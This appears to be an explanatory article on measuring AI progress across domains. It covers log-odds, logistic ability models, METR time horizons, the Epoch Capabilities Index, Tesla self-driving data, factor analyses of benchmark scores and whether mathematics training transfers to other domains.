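# Why AI benchmark scores rise faster in some domains than in others

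## Benchmarks, domains and speed of progress

AI systems improve faster at some tasks than at others. Researchers track this progress with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The result is usually the percentage of tasks that a model (a trained AI system such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude) gets right. The frontier score is the best score that any model had reached on a benchmark by a given date. Claims that AI is improving quickly in one field and slowly in another are based mostly on the history of frontier scores.

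A domain is a family of tasks that draw on similar skills. Nine of them matter here, each with the kind of task that a benchmark might contain:

| Domain | Sample task |
|---|---|
| Coding | Write functions that match payments arriving from different time zones and currencies, without booking any of them twice |
| Mathematics | Solve a contest problem whose answer is one whole number |
| Factual recall | Give the year in which an obscure treaty took effect, without looking it up |
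| Visual perception | Count how often two coloured lines cross in a drawing |
| Physical reasoning | Look at a picture of a ball above some ramps and say where it will land |
| Computer use | Sort a column in a desktop spreadsheet with mouse and keyboard |
| Cybersecurity | Find a flaw in a program and write an input that exploits it |
| Life sciences | Read a laboratory protocol that failed and pick the step to change |
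| Open-ended work | Design a new test of AI ability that researchers would want to use |

The payments task comes from a collection by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems. Experts needed 23 hours and 37 minutes on average to complete it, according to Marcus in *The latest AI scaling graph*. METR included the test-design task in an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR's staff found none of the AI-designed tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which drew on MIT Technology Review. A program can check whether the payment code works, but a person has to judge the test designs.

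A benchmark score depends on both the model and its harness, the software around the model in a test, including its tools, memory and number of attempts. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR tests and adjusts its harness on a small set of practice tasks, then runs each task in the main set six times. Public leaderboards have looser standards, and entries with different harnesses may not be comparable. OSWorld's creators attributed 75% of the failures they examined on the benchmark, which tests desktop computer tasks, to inaccurate mouse clicks. Citing this finding, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) suggested that poor tools might explain the low scores in computer use. It added that they might not explain similarly low scores on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying structure instead of a picture of it.

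A benchmark saturates when top models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends, estimates that this tends to happen within one to three years. Researchers then write a harder test, and Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that the new scores are not comparable with the old ones. Models can also saturate a benchmark without mastering the skill it tests. By 2018, language models had beaten people on a reading comprehension benchmark but were still useless for most tasks.

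Models acquire their abilities in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict large amounts of text and other data, and in doing so picks up grammar, facts and patterns of reasoning. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, its attempts are scored, and training makes the behaviour behind the successful ones more likely. When an automatic check does the scoring, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

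### Why percentage points mislead

Suppose the frontier score on a coding benchmark rises from 5% to 50%, while the frontier score on a vision benchmark rises from 27.5% to 72.5%. Both gain 45 points, but the odds of success improve nineteenfold on the coding benchmark, from 1:19 to 1:1, and only about sevenfold on the vision benchmark.

The difference shows up in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the success rate divided by the failure rate, ln(p / (1 − p)). The coding gain is 2.94 in log-odds, about 50% larger than the vision gain of 1.94. Using log-odds matters just as much for scores near 100%. A rise from 90% to 99% is only 9 points, but it cuts failures tenfold and equals 2.40 in log-odds, more than the vision benchmark's 45-point gain.

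Multiple-choice scores need to be adjusted for guessing before they are converted to log-odds. With four options, blind guessing yields 25%, so a raw score of 40% is only a fifth of the way from guessing to a perfect score, and the log-odds should be calculated from 20%, not 40%. Faulty questions can also put the real ceiling below 100%.

The value of a gain depends on the task, and log-odds do not measure it. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* contrasts an autopilot, where the last fraction of a percent of reliability may matter most, with scientific breakthroughs, where any success rate above zero could be transformative.

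### The logistic model

Most comparisons across domains use some version of one formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is the benchmark's slope. When ability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. As ability increases, the expected score rises slowly from near zero, then steeply, then flattens towards 100%. The formula comes from item response theory, which educational testers developed to compare students who had taken different exams.

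The formula can be rearranged so that the log-odds of the score equal a(C − D). Equal steps in log-odds therefore represent equal steps in ability on any one benchmark, but not across benchmarks, because their slopes differ. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example with two benchmarks of equal difficulty. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. Going from 20% to 80% on either benchmark requires an increase of 2.77 in log-odds. Dividing 2.77 by each slope gives the ability a model must gain, which is about 35 points on WeirdML but only about 13 on ARC-AGI.

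If ability rises from 140 to 150 on Epoch's scale, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI. Someone who used each test to measure progress in its domain would conclude that AI had progressed more than twice as fast on abstract puzzles, although the underlying ability rose by the same amount. Converting the scores to log-odds does not remove the difference (the gains are 0.8 and 2.1), because it corrects for a benchmark's position on the curve but not for its slope.

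Difficulty varies just as widely within a domain. GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model from August 2025, scored 78% on a mock version of the AIME, an American school mathematics contest, and 19% on FrontierMath, a set of much harder problems. Epoch AI lists both results for the same reasoning setting.

The formula's reliability is disputed. The y-axis essay objects that the intervals on the ability scale depend on the assumed shape of the curve, that other shapes can fit the data equally well, and that nobody has shown that all benchmarks share the same shape. It also says that benchmarks released from 2024 onwards separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older ones, and that most of the new ones test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Part of the acceleration that many analysts see in 2024 could therefore be an artefact of the tests. The essay acknowledges that the case is far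 from conclusive, but it is a reason to check how sharply a benchmark separates models before concluding that its domain is progressing unusually fast.

### Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes skilled people. It pays professionals to attempt each task and uses the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For each AI system, it then fits a logistic curve relating the chance of success to task length. The system's time horizon is the task length at which it has a stated chance of success, usually 50%. In the formula above, D becomes the logarithm of the task's length and C the logarithm of the time horizon.

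The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon, by an amount that depends on how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. In its 2025 comparison, METR estimated that the log-odds of success on its own tasks fall by an average of roughly 0.6 per doubling of task length. Going from 50% to 80% success raises the log-odds by 1.39, which takes 2.3 halvings of task length at that slope, so the 80% horizon should be about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

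The doubling time is the calendar time the horizon takes to double. METR (2026) estimated it at about seven months for 2019 to 2025.

AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that a system works unattended for two hours. The chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, rather than being 50% on every two-hour task. When METR gave GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, tasks that take experts between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

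Some doublings of an AI system's time horizon are harder than others. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

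Time horizons also depend on the choice of tasks. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's method to the WeirdML benchmark, gives GPT-5 a horizon of 14.5 hours, while Lee (2026) reports roughly three hours on METR's own tasks in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*. The method also needs tasks that a model fails. Lee notes that Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection, which left METR with an estimate of 12 hours and a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. In May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks at the time, and its November update added much longer tasks.

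The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on different benchmarks into a single score, without using human times. Epoch AI's *Overview* puts the number of benchmarks at 41. Epoch AI compares models to chess players and benchmarks to chess puzzles, each with its own rating. A statistical procedure estimates the model abilities, benchmark difficulties and benchmark slopes that together best fit all the scores. It can therefore compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that enough other models' results link them.

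The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has arbitrary units. Epoch fixed Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so a score of 150 is not "15% better" than 130, but gaps between models and changes in pace can be compared. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, a METR report of November 2026 found that the scores of Anthropic's models on Anthropic's own version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before.

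The ECI is of limited use for comparing domains. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who developed the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, admit that no single number really captures what a model can do. Epoch also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does better on mathematics than its other results would suggest. But according to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, the method scales every domain to the general pace, so these indices cannot show whether mathematics has progressed faster than coding.

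### Level, speed and distance from humans

Arguments about uneven progress often fail to distinguish a domain's level of performance, its rate of improvement and its distance from human performance. In METR's 2025 comparison of nine benchmarks, for example, time horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning but were growing at a similar rate, which put computer use about two years behind.

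Measuring how far a model is from humans requires a human score on the same benchmark, in addition to the model's score and its rate of improvement. People completed about 72% of the tasks in OSWorld, so a model at 50% is still behind them. Most people could not begin to answer the questions in FrontierMath, so a model at 50% there would be far ahead of the ordinary person, though perhaps behind a specialist. The comparison also depends on which humans take the test. METR's contractors have little background in a task, much like new hires, and the y-axis essay reports that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than the contractors on tasks from code the engineers maintained. A tenfold difference is 3.3 doublings, or nearly two years of progress at a doubling time of seven months.

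None of these quantities applies directly to ordinary work. METR observed in 2025 that benchmark tasks are nearly always cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. It also thought it plausible that people build benchmarks where they expect progress soon, which would overrepresent fast-moving domains. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's internal data that the tasks AI can handle in real research are much shorter than extrapolated benchmark horizons imply.

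There are four competing explanations for why scores rise faster in some domains than in others. The first is that one general ability improves performance in every domain, and much of the apparent unevenness comes from how difficult the tests are and how steeply their scores rise with ability. The second is that progress is fastest where a program can check answers with little computation, because reinforcement learning works best there. The third is that progress depends on money and attention, because developers put their staff, data and computing power into the skills that customers and rivals care about. The fourth is that progress depends on data and model size, because a model can learn only what its training material contains and what it has the capacity to store.

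## Measured speeds side by side

Few researchers have measured several domains with a single method. METR published the fullest direct comparison, *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*, in July 2025, so it describes the models of early 2025. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the time horizon for software and research tasks in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. The July study applied it to science questions, contest mathematics, computer use, video and driving.

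### How the comparison works

METR relied almost entirely on public scores from nine existing benchmarks. It chose benchmarks that had scores for many leading AI systems and some basis, though often a weak one, for estimating how long the tasks take people. For GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, METR averaged the times two experts had noted. For OSWorld, it used the length of human demonstrations. For LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, Thomas Kwa drew on his own practice for job interviews and assumed about 8 minutes for an easy problem, 20 for a medium one and 40 for a hard one. For the mock AIME, he assumed that the longest of the 15 questions takes five times as long as the shortest.

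For some benchmarks, METR also divided the human time by the human success rate, which gives the total time spent if people try the task one after another until somebody succeeds. This correction adds 38% to the time for every OSWorld task. It multiplies the time for the last AIME question by ten, because METR estimated that even a strong contestant solves that question only 10% of the time.

The curve that METR fitted can be written as

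chance of success = c + (1 − c) / (1 + exp(−β · log₂(h / t)))

Here t is how long the task takes people, h is the system's time horizon, and c is the chance of guessing correctly. METR set c to 0 for free-response questions, 1/4 for questions with four options, and 1/1000 for the AIME, whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999. Guessing aside, the log-odds of success fall by the slope β each time the task length doubles.

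Where METR had scores for individual tasks or difficulty levels, it chose the horizon h and slope β that made those scores most probable. Many leaderboards give only an overall percentage, which isn't enough to determine both values. For those, METR assumed a slope of about 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon at which the predicted average score equals the actual one.

The assumption matters most when a score is far from 50%. Suppose a system solves 80% of a set of free-response tasks that all take people 10 minutes. Its horizon is 50 minutes with a slope of 0.6, but 22 minutes with a slope of 1.2. METR ran into this problem on LiveCodeBench, where the true slope is much steeper than 0.6 and the shortcut made progress look faster than it was. On METR's own tasks, the shortcut usually came within 25% of the full method.

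### Speeds and gaps in early 2025

METR estimated a trend using only the systems that had set a new record on a benchmark. The table's last column shows METR's doubling times as growth over a year.

| Domain | Tests | 50% horizon | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions, mathematics and software | GPQA Diamond, MATH, mock AIME, LiveCodeBench, METR's own tasks | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months | 4-fold to 64-fold |
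| Contest mathematics alone | Mock AIME | Within the range above | About 3 months | 16-fold |
| Computer use | OSWorld, WebArena | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar to the first row | Similar to the first row |
| Self-driving | Tesla's driver-assistance software | Not comparable | About 20 months | 1.5-fold |

METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, but the speeds differed greatly. At these rates, the mock AIME horizon doubles between six and seven times in the time the self-driving horizon takes to double once.

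METR (2026) put the usual error in horizon estimates at a factor of about two in each direction, so if the estimates are 100 minutes for science and 150 minutes for mathematics, the true horizons could be equal. An error of that size cannot explain the gap between computer use and software.

A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings. At one doubling every four months, computer use would need about 23 months to reach the horizon that software had already reached. The delay would be about 21 months for a 40-fold gap and 27 months for a 100-fold gap.

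This calculation treats all doublings as equally hard, but Nguyen and Fithian found that this is false for software tasks. If software was at 100 minutes and computer use at 2, then 3.9 of the 5.6 doublings between them were in the range from 2 to 30 minutes, where they found that difficulty hardly rises. If computer-use tasks follow the same pattern, which nobody has shown, computer use might have been closer to software than a two-year gap suggests.

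The finding that computer use was improving at a similar rate is weaker than the finding that it was behind. METR had only overall scores for OSWorld, and the slope it assumed affects the estimated speed as well as the level. If tasks are of similar length, the number of doublings per year is roughly the yearly gain in log-odds divided by the slope, so a true slope of 1.2 instead of 0.6 would make the real doubling time twice as long. METR said its uncertainty about OSWorld was high and put getting task-level results for it at the top of its list of follow-up experiments.

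The 40-to-100-fold figure remained in use after newer models had replaced the ones it was based on. METR repeated it in January 2026, and *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cited it in November, with the 2025 study as its source. It is a measurement of early 2025, and computer-use scores have changed since then.

### The self-driving trend

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software steers, brakes and accelerates while a person supervises. The FSD Community Tracker collects drivers' reports of disengagements, which are times they had to take over. A disengagement is critical if safety was at stake, such as when the car was about to run a red light, and non-critical otherwise, such as when the car was in the wrong lane.

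METR converted the tracker's distances into driving times by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways, and weighted the two equally. It counted an hour of driving without a disengagement as success on an hour-long task. If disengagements occur at a constant rate, once every k minutes on average, the chance of driving t minutes without one is exp(−t/k). That chance falls to 50% at t = k · ln 2, so the time horizon is about 69% of the average time between disengagements.

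In July 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the tracker showed a critical disengagement about every 340 miles on the newest version. If half of those miles were in cities, the average time between disengagements is 8.5 hours and the horizon is 5.9 hours. Such figures depend heavily on the mix of roads. In January, when Fortune (2025) looked at city driving alone, the distance was 40 miles, up from 21.

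Improvement seems to have sped up since METR's study. *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a personal blog's analysis of the tracker's data up to June 2026, gives 128 miles per critical disengagement for version 10.12.2, 395 for version 13.2.9 and 1,950 for version 14 as a whole. That is a 15-fold increase in about four years, or close to one doubling a year. The blog's fit, which weights recent versions more heavily, has a doubling time of 0.97 years.

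Progress was uneven over those four years. The distance barely changed between versions 11 and 12 (208 and 209 miles), then rose more than ninefold. The data come from volunteers, and small samples can be misleading. Version 14.1 briefly appeared to manage 9,300 city miles between critical disengagements, based on a few early-access drives. The best available estimate of Tesla's doubling time is about one year, but it is imprecise, and it can't be compared exactly with METR's 20 months because METR treats road types differently.

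Tesla's record also probably doesn't show what the best self-driving systems can do. METR thought that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, was probably far ahead, but Waymo does not publish the necessary data. The hundredth mile of a drive need not be harder than the first, so a longer driving horizon means that the software fails less often, whereas a longer horizon on the AIME means that a model can solve harder problems. The slow driving trend is therefore weak evidence that AI learns physical skills slowly in general.

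### Where task length does not measure difficulty

Time horizons make sense only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR therefore excluded a benchmark from its main analysis if more than half of the models on it had a slope below 0.25. At that slope, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by only 1.28.

The video domain failed the test. On Video-MME, a set of questions about videos, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 81.7% on videos shorter than two minutes and 67.4% on videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that trend would put the model's horizon above 1,000 minutes, although the longest videos last about an hour. A person who can skip through a video can also answer a question in much less time than the video lasts.

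METR considered whether long stretches of irrelevant footage were hiding a real relationship between video length and success rate. It ran GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on the 3,000 questions of CG-Bench, which marks the parts of each video that a viewer needs. Each doubling of the relevant footage lowered the success rate by 0.9 percentage points, but the confidence interval included zero. METR's explanation is that a longer video does not require more steps of reasoning. Each additional step in a long programming task is another chance to fail, whereas a question about a film may depend on the same two or three scenes whether the film lasts ten minutes or an hour.

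The price of freelance work also didn't predict success, which is more surprising because higher pay should roughly reflect more hours of work. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of real freelance programming jobs, the success rate of o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, had no significant correlation with price. METR still had no explanation in its January 2026 note.

*The “Length” of “Horizons”* objects more broadly that hours may not be a common unit for different kinds of difficulty, such as the physical difficulty of digging a canal across Mexico and the interpersonal difficulty of persuading Vladimir Putin to end the war in Ukraine. This argument counts more against a single ranking of domains by horizon than against a trend within one domain, and the essay accepts that the measure may be useful for particular capabilities. METR's video result gives the objection some support, since length did not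 track difficulty even within that domain.

*BRIDGE* (2026) describes a way to infer human task times from models' results by tying a statistical scale of difficulty to known human times. This could extend time horizons to benchmarks on which nobody has timed people. In a new domain, however, the method would work only if difficulty were related to the time people take, and METR found no such relationship for video.

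METR's own tasks may also be skewed toward areas where people expect progress, since METR says it mostly builds tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage within one or two years. Its comparison also left out most of what managers and nurses do, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States. Even when tasks are similar, AI can master them many years apart. Computers surpassed the best humans at chess in 1997, but at Go only in 2016.

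### Why Epoch's domain indices cannot settle the matter

Epoch AI's domain indices don't require human task times, but they are scaled to the general pace of progress, which removes the differences in speed between domains. For each index, Epoch AI keeps the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates only the models' abilities, using their scores in that domain.

A domain index calculated with slopes from the general fit can hide that domain's faster progress. Suppose the frontier score on an ordinary benchmark rises from 20% to 80% while general ability rises by 14 points. The log-odds rise by 2.77, so the fitted slope is about 0.2. Now suppose a mathematics benchmark makes the same climb in half the time, while general ability rises by only 7 points. The general fit has a single ability for each model, so it accounts for the faster climb with a steeper slope,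 about 0.4. Calculating the mathematics index with that slope gives a gain of 2.77 divided by 0.4, or about 7 points. The index therefore rises at the same pace as general ability, even though mathematics progressed twice as fast.

The general index contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, so for the cybersecurity index Epoch adds 34 of them, refits all the benchmarks together, and then follows the same procedure. The extra data make the index more informative about individual models, but the index still does not measure how fast the domain is improving.

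The indices can show which models are unusually good at something and when there is a sudden jump in one domain. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have mostly scored higher on software than their general scores would predict, and lower on mathematics. The mathematics gap may be closing, since Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 scored within one point of their general scores in mathematics. The indices compare models only with other AI models, so a high mathematics score does not mean that a model is closer to human level in mathematics than in software.

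### A comparison across occupations in 2026

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) covered a much wider range of work in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. They gave 41 language models more than 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, across 22 job families from law to farming. People with experience of the work rated the answers from 1 to 9, where 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without changes.

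In the second quarter of 2024, leading models succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take people an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, they succeeded on more than 70%. The failure rate took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve, but the time horizon doubled every 2.7 months, faster than METR's estimate of a doubling every four months for software.

The two figures are compatible because task length had little effect on success. A tenfold increase in length lowered the log-odds of success by only 0.27, or about 0.08 per doubling. With a slope this shallow, a small improvement at every length greatly increases the length at which the success rate is 50%. The doubling time is the slope divided by the rate at which the log-odds improve, so the same rate of improvement on tasks with METR's slope of 0.6 would have given a doubling time of about 20 months, as slow as METR's figure for Tesla.

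METR's rule would have excluded these tasks, since 0.08 is far below its minimum of 0.25. Mertens and colleagues prefer the change in success rates for the same reason. Doubling times can be very misleading here. Under their strictest quality standard, which requires answers better than an average worker's, the horizon doubled every 1.6 months, while the failure rate took 3.2 to 4.5 years to halve.

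Newer models' success rates rose by broadly similar amounts in nearly all job families, although the average level ranged from 50% in legal work to 69% in installation, maintenance and repair, where only the text-based tasks counted. This is better evidence that progress is even across occupations than that it is even across skills, because every task was a self-contained text, the models could not open files or use software, and answers were limited to 700 words. The study therefore could not detect a lag in vision or computer use like the one METR found. Its data end in the third quarter of 2025.

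Measurements of newer models come mainly from software. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) examined METR's software series up to models released in April 2026 and found that all eight of the later frontier models had longer 50% horizons than the earlier trend predicted, typically by a factor of 3.6. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) collected historical scores by domain and found far fewer repeated public measurements outside mathematics and software, partly because tests of AI agents often depend on websites and tools that change. Speeds also varied within software, where short programming problems were often close to saturation while several broader engineering benchmarks remained much harder.

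## The view that one general ability lifts every domain

If one general ability raises scores in every domain, scores rise faster in some domains mostly because of differences between the tests. A domain seems to improve quickly if its popular tests are just beyond what the best models can do and a small gain in ability raises scores a lot. It seems to improve slowly if scores on its tests rise only a little as ability grows.

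There is good evidence for this view. METR found similar rates of improvement in computer use and software, and Mertens and colleagues found similar rates across nearly all job families. New models also tend to improve on many unrelated tests at once. For example, Google claimed the best score on nineteen diverse benchmarks when it released Gemini 3 in late 2025.

### How closely benchmarks agree

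Epoch AI measured the agreement with rank correlations, which compare how two benchmarks rank the same models. A value of 1 means the same order, 0 no relation and −1 the reverse order. The median correlation across 17 benchmarks was 0.73, with every pair sharing at least five models. It was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category (mathematics, coding, reasoning or other) and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. A model's rank on one mathematics test therefore predicts its rank on a coding test almost as well as its rank on a second mathematics test.

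Epoch AI itself points out that these figures are weakened by including models released years apart, which almost any test would rank in the same order. Its data for METR's time horizons run from GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model, to Claude Opus 4.5 from 2025, and any test would put GPT-2 XL near the bottom. Rankings can differ more between benchmarks that cover only recent models. Children's shoe sizes and vocabularies correlate for a similar reason, since both grow with age, but no single ability lies behind them.

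Rank correlations also don't measure how fast scores rise. If models rank in the same order on two benchmarks, the correlation is 1 even when scores rise by 50 points on one and by 5 on the other. The correlations are good evidence that the same models tend to lead in every domain, but not that the domains progress at the same pace.

### Principal component analysis and "Claudiness"

Principal component analysis (PCA) tests how much of a table of scores a single number per model can reproduce. Take four invented models and three tests:

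| Model | Coding | Mathematics | Vision | Model's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 35 | 30 | 35 |
| B | 40 | 45 | 50 | 45 |
| C | 50 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| D | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 |

The average on each test is 50, and the squared distances of the twelve scores from 50 add up to 1,700. The first component in PCA is the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from model to model, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. Here every test has the same weight, 0.58, so the first component is proportional to the model's average. Predicting each score from the model's average gives the four mathematics scores exactly and misses each of the other eight by 5 points. The squared errors add up to 200, so the first component accounts for 1,500 of the 1,700, or 88% of the variance.

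PCA then repeats the search on the remaining variation. The second component accounts for the remaining 12% and has a weight of 0.71 on coding, 0 on mathematics and −0.71 on vision. It separates A and D, which are better at coding than at vision, from B and C.

In Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), Greg Burnham applied PCA to the data behind the ECI. He kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, converted the scores to log-odds, and filled the gaps using the five most similar models. The first component explained about half the variance. All its weights were positive, and the twelve he lists, which make up 80% of the total, ranged only from 0.19 to 0.30. A general ability should produce this pattern, though filling gaps from similar models probably makes the pattern look somewhat neater than it is.

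Most of the other half looked like noise. Burnham compared each component with those from random data of the same shape, and only the second was even borderline significant. It had positive weights on tests of agentic work, meaning tasks that a model carries out over many steps: simulated office jobs (0.42), two desktop-computer benchmarks (0.37 and 0.35) and the factory-building game Factorio (0.33). It had negative weights on questions about videos (−0.35), visual physics puzzles (−0.28) and the hardest tier of FrontierMath (−0.26). A colleague recognised the pattern as Anthropic's Claude, and Burnham named it "Claudiness". The five models that scored highest on it were all from Anthropic, and the five lowest, including GPT-5, were all from OpenAI.

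### Why factor studies disagree

Factor analysis, a close relative of PCA, is meant to separate the variation that tests share from the variation specific to each test. Two early studies of language models used it and got different results.

Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed 591 models on 12 tests. Every correlation between tests was positive, with a mean of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for people taking ability tests. A general factor, meaning a single dimension along which scores rise and fall together, accounted for 65.6% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people. Ilić and Gignac also found a weaker factor for knowledge and reading. But nine of the twelve tests came from MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, and none tested spatial ability. The researchers acknowledged that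 the similarity of the tests may have inflated the general factor.

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) found three factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. Comprehension explained 33% of the variance, language modelling (predicting the next word) 31% and reasoning 17%. Reasoning had a correlation of 0.51 with comprehension but only 0.22 with language modelling, and the confidence interval for the lower figure included zero. Models given extra training on following requests (instruction tuning) tended to be better at reasoning and worse at language modelling. If one general ability lifted both, they should have moved in the same direction. However, the sample was small, and the three-factor model fitted the data poorly by the usual measures.

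The ADeLe Team, which rates tasks on 18 abilities defined in advance, blames such disagreements on narrow sets of tests and on the changing population of models. Factor analysis can detect an ability only if models differ in it, so an ability that nearly all models have, or nearly all lack, does not appear as a factor. This is a serious problem for using a general factor to explain uneven progress, because a domain where all models score close to zero has almost no variation to analyse and drops out of the analysis just when it is furthest behind.

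A much larger study, *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026), supports a compromise in which performance reflects a general factor plus a separate remainder for each benchmark. The researchers chose this structure from six candidates, ranging from wholly separate abilities to a single one, using more than 4,000 openly available models and six text benchmarks. For every tenfold increase in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, the general factor rose by 1.05 on their scale, and the remainder for MMLU-Pro, a test heavy on knowledge, rose by 0.52. The remainders for the other five benchmarks changed by between −0.08 and 0.13, so size helped on those benchmarks almost entirely through the general factor.

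Training choices had a less uniform effect. Models set up to follow instructions in a chat format scored 1.82 higher on the remainder for instruction following and 1.03 lower on the one for MuSR, which tests reasoning about long stories. Hardy and colleagues suggest that there may be a trade-off. When they ranked models by the general factor alone, about 90% of the leaderboard's top tenth stayed in the top tenth, but only one model in the top 1% stayed in the top 1%. A general factor can separate strong models from weak ones but is little help in identifying which of the strongest is best at a particular task. All six benchmarks use text, and many of the models are variants of a few originals, so the study can't show whether the same factor extends to vision or computer use.

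Researchers are still testing whether one general factor or several separate skills better describe AI capabilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) tracks the general factor over time, while *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* fits four skill axes instead of one.

### Deep and contingent worlds

Burnham describes two possible worlds that would produce a dominant first component. In the "deep" world, one ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, and all a developer can do is raise it. In the "contingent" world, many independent abilities each need their own work, and developers do all of it because customers want models that can do everything.

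AI has looked narrow at some times and general at others. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat the best human players but could do nothing else. Early language models learned only to predict text from the web, but they overtook specialised programs at one language task after another.

Benchmark scores look nearly the same in both worlds. The four invented models above would have the same 88% component whether their developers had improved a single ability or had three separate teams work on coding, mathematics and vision. Burnham leans slightly towards the contingent world because of Claudiness. Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. He does not consider this strong evidence, and the Claudiness component should be treated with caution because its statistical significance is borderline.

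He suggests looking for an uncontaminated benchmark of something unusual and checking whether it follows the general component. But outsiders don't know what developers trained their models on, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Tests that top models do badly on also attract more attention, which skews the choice of benchmark.

If one general ability lifts every domain, scores in a slow domain should keep rising even if nobody works on it, because it benefits from every improvement made elsewhere. They would stop rising when spending on that domain stops if progress instead depends on work specific to it.

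### Does training on mathematics help with anything else?

This view depends mainly on whether training in one domain raises scores in unrelated ones. Experiments can test this by training a model on one domain and comparing its scores in the others before and after.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained Alibaba's open model Qwen3-14B only on mathematics problems. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers. Its average score on four mathematics benchmarks rose from 27.7% to 53.8%. It also improved from 29.7% to 40.6% on the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench and from 42.6% to 57.7% on the science questions of GPQA Diamond. Its score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, barely changed (69.2% to 70.0%).

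Another copy learned by imitating a larger model's worked solutions to the same problems. It reached 49.8% in mathematics, nearly as high, but fell to 21.9% on LiveCodeBench and 42.3% on IFEval. The benefit to other domains therefore depends on how a model learns mathematics as well as how much mathematics it learns.

In October 2026, Cheng, Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a second model, Google's Gemma-3-12B, in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. They trained both models with reinforcement learning on 48,000 mathematics problems for 200 steps. In each step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 512 problems. The table shows some of the scores before and after training, in percent.

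| Benchmark | Skill | Qwen3-14B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Mathematics | 75.5 → 87.4 | 80.9 → 82.9 |
| AIME 2024 | Contest mathematics | 14.3 → 33.1 | 25.9 → 28.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming | 29.4 → 35.3 | 30.5 → 30.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | Science questions | 42.4 → 47.3 | 38.1 → 35.9 |
| ACPBench | Planning | 54.3 → 66.1 | 69.3 → 65.0 |
| ToolUse | Calling software tools | 30.9 → 22.7 | 43.3 → 52.6 |
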